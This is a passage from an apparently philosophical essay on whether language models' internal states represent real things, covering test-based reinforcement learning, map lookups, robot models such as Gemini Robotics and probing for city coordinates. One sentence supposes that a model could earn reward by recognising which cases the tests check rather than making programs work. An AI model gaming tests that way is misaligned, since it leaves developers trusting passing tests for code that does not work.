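reward = 1 if every test passes, 0 otherwise

If a state that tracks a file's contents persists through this training, it does so because the reward depended on the actual file, not on a judge deciding whether the answer looked right. Cojocariu's point about borrowed contact is weaker here, although a person may have written the tests.

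This kind of training gives functions only to states that affect the reward. Training a model to fix programs won't give its coordinates for Lyon a new function, though training it to plan journeys might, if the reward depends on whether the journeys succeed. The reward can also differ from what the developers wanted. A model that earns it by recognising which cases the tests check may develop states about the tests rather than about whether the program works.

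When a model queries a map service without further training, it receives information that depends on the current map, which makes its causal link to Lyon more direct. But its weights stay the same, so its states gain no new function on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. They take the same view of SayCan, a system that connects an already trained language model to a robot. Adding images isn't enough either if the training rewards only matching pictures with captions. They see a better case in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, readings from the robot's body and records of actions. Some states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect.

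With such systems it is also less clear what has the representation. If a model looks up Lyon's position, saves it in a file and reads it again an hour later, the representation may belong to the model, the file or the two combined. Probing only the model's activations could miss it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about features of the world for which people have no concept. A probe fitted to latitudes and longitudes couldn't reveal this directly, because it always outputs latitudes and longitudes, but its errors might. If a probe consistently placed cities linked by a fast railway closer together than they are, the model's states might be tracking something more like travel time than distance.
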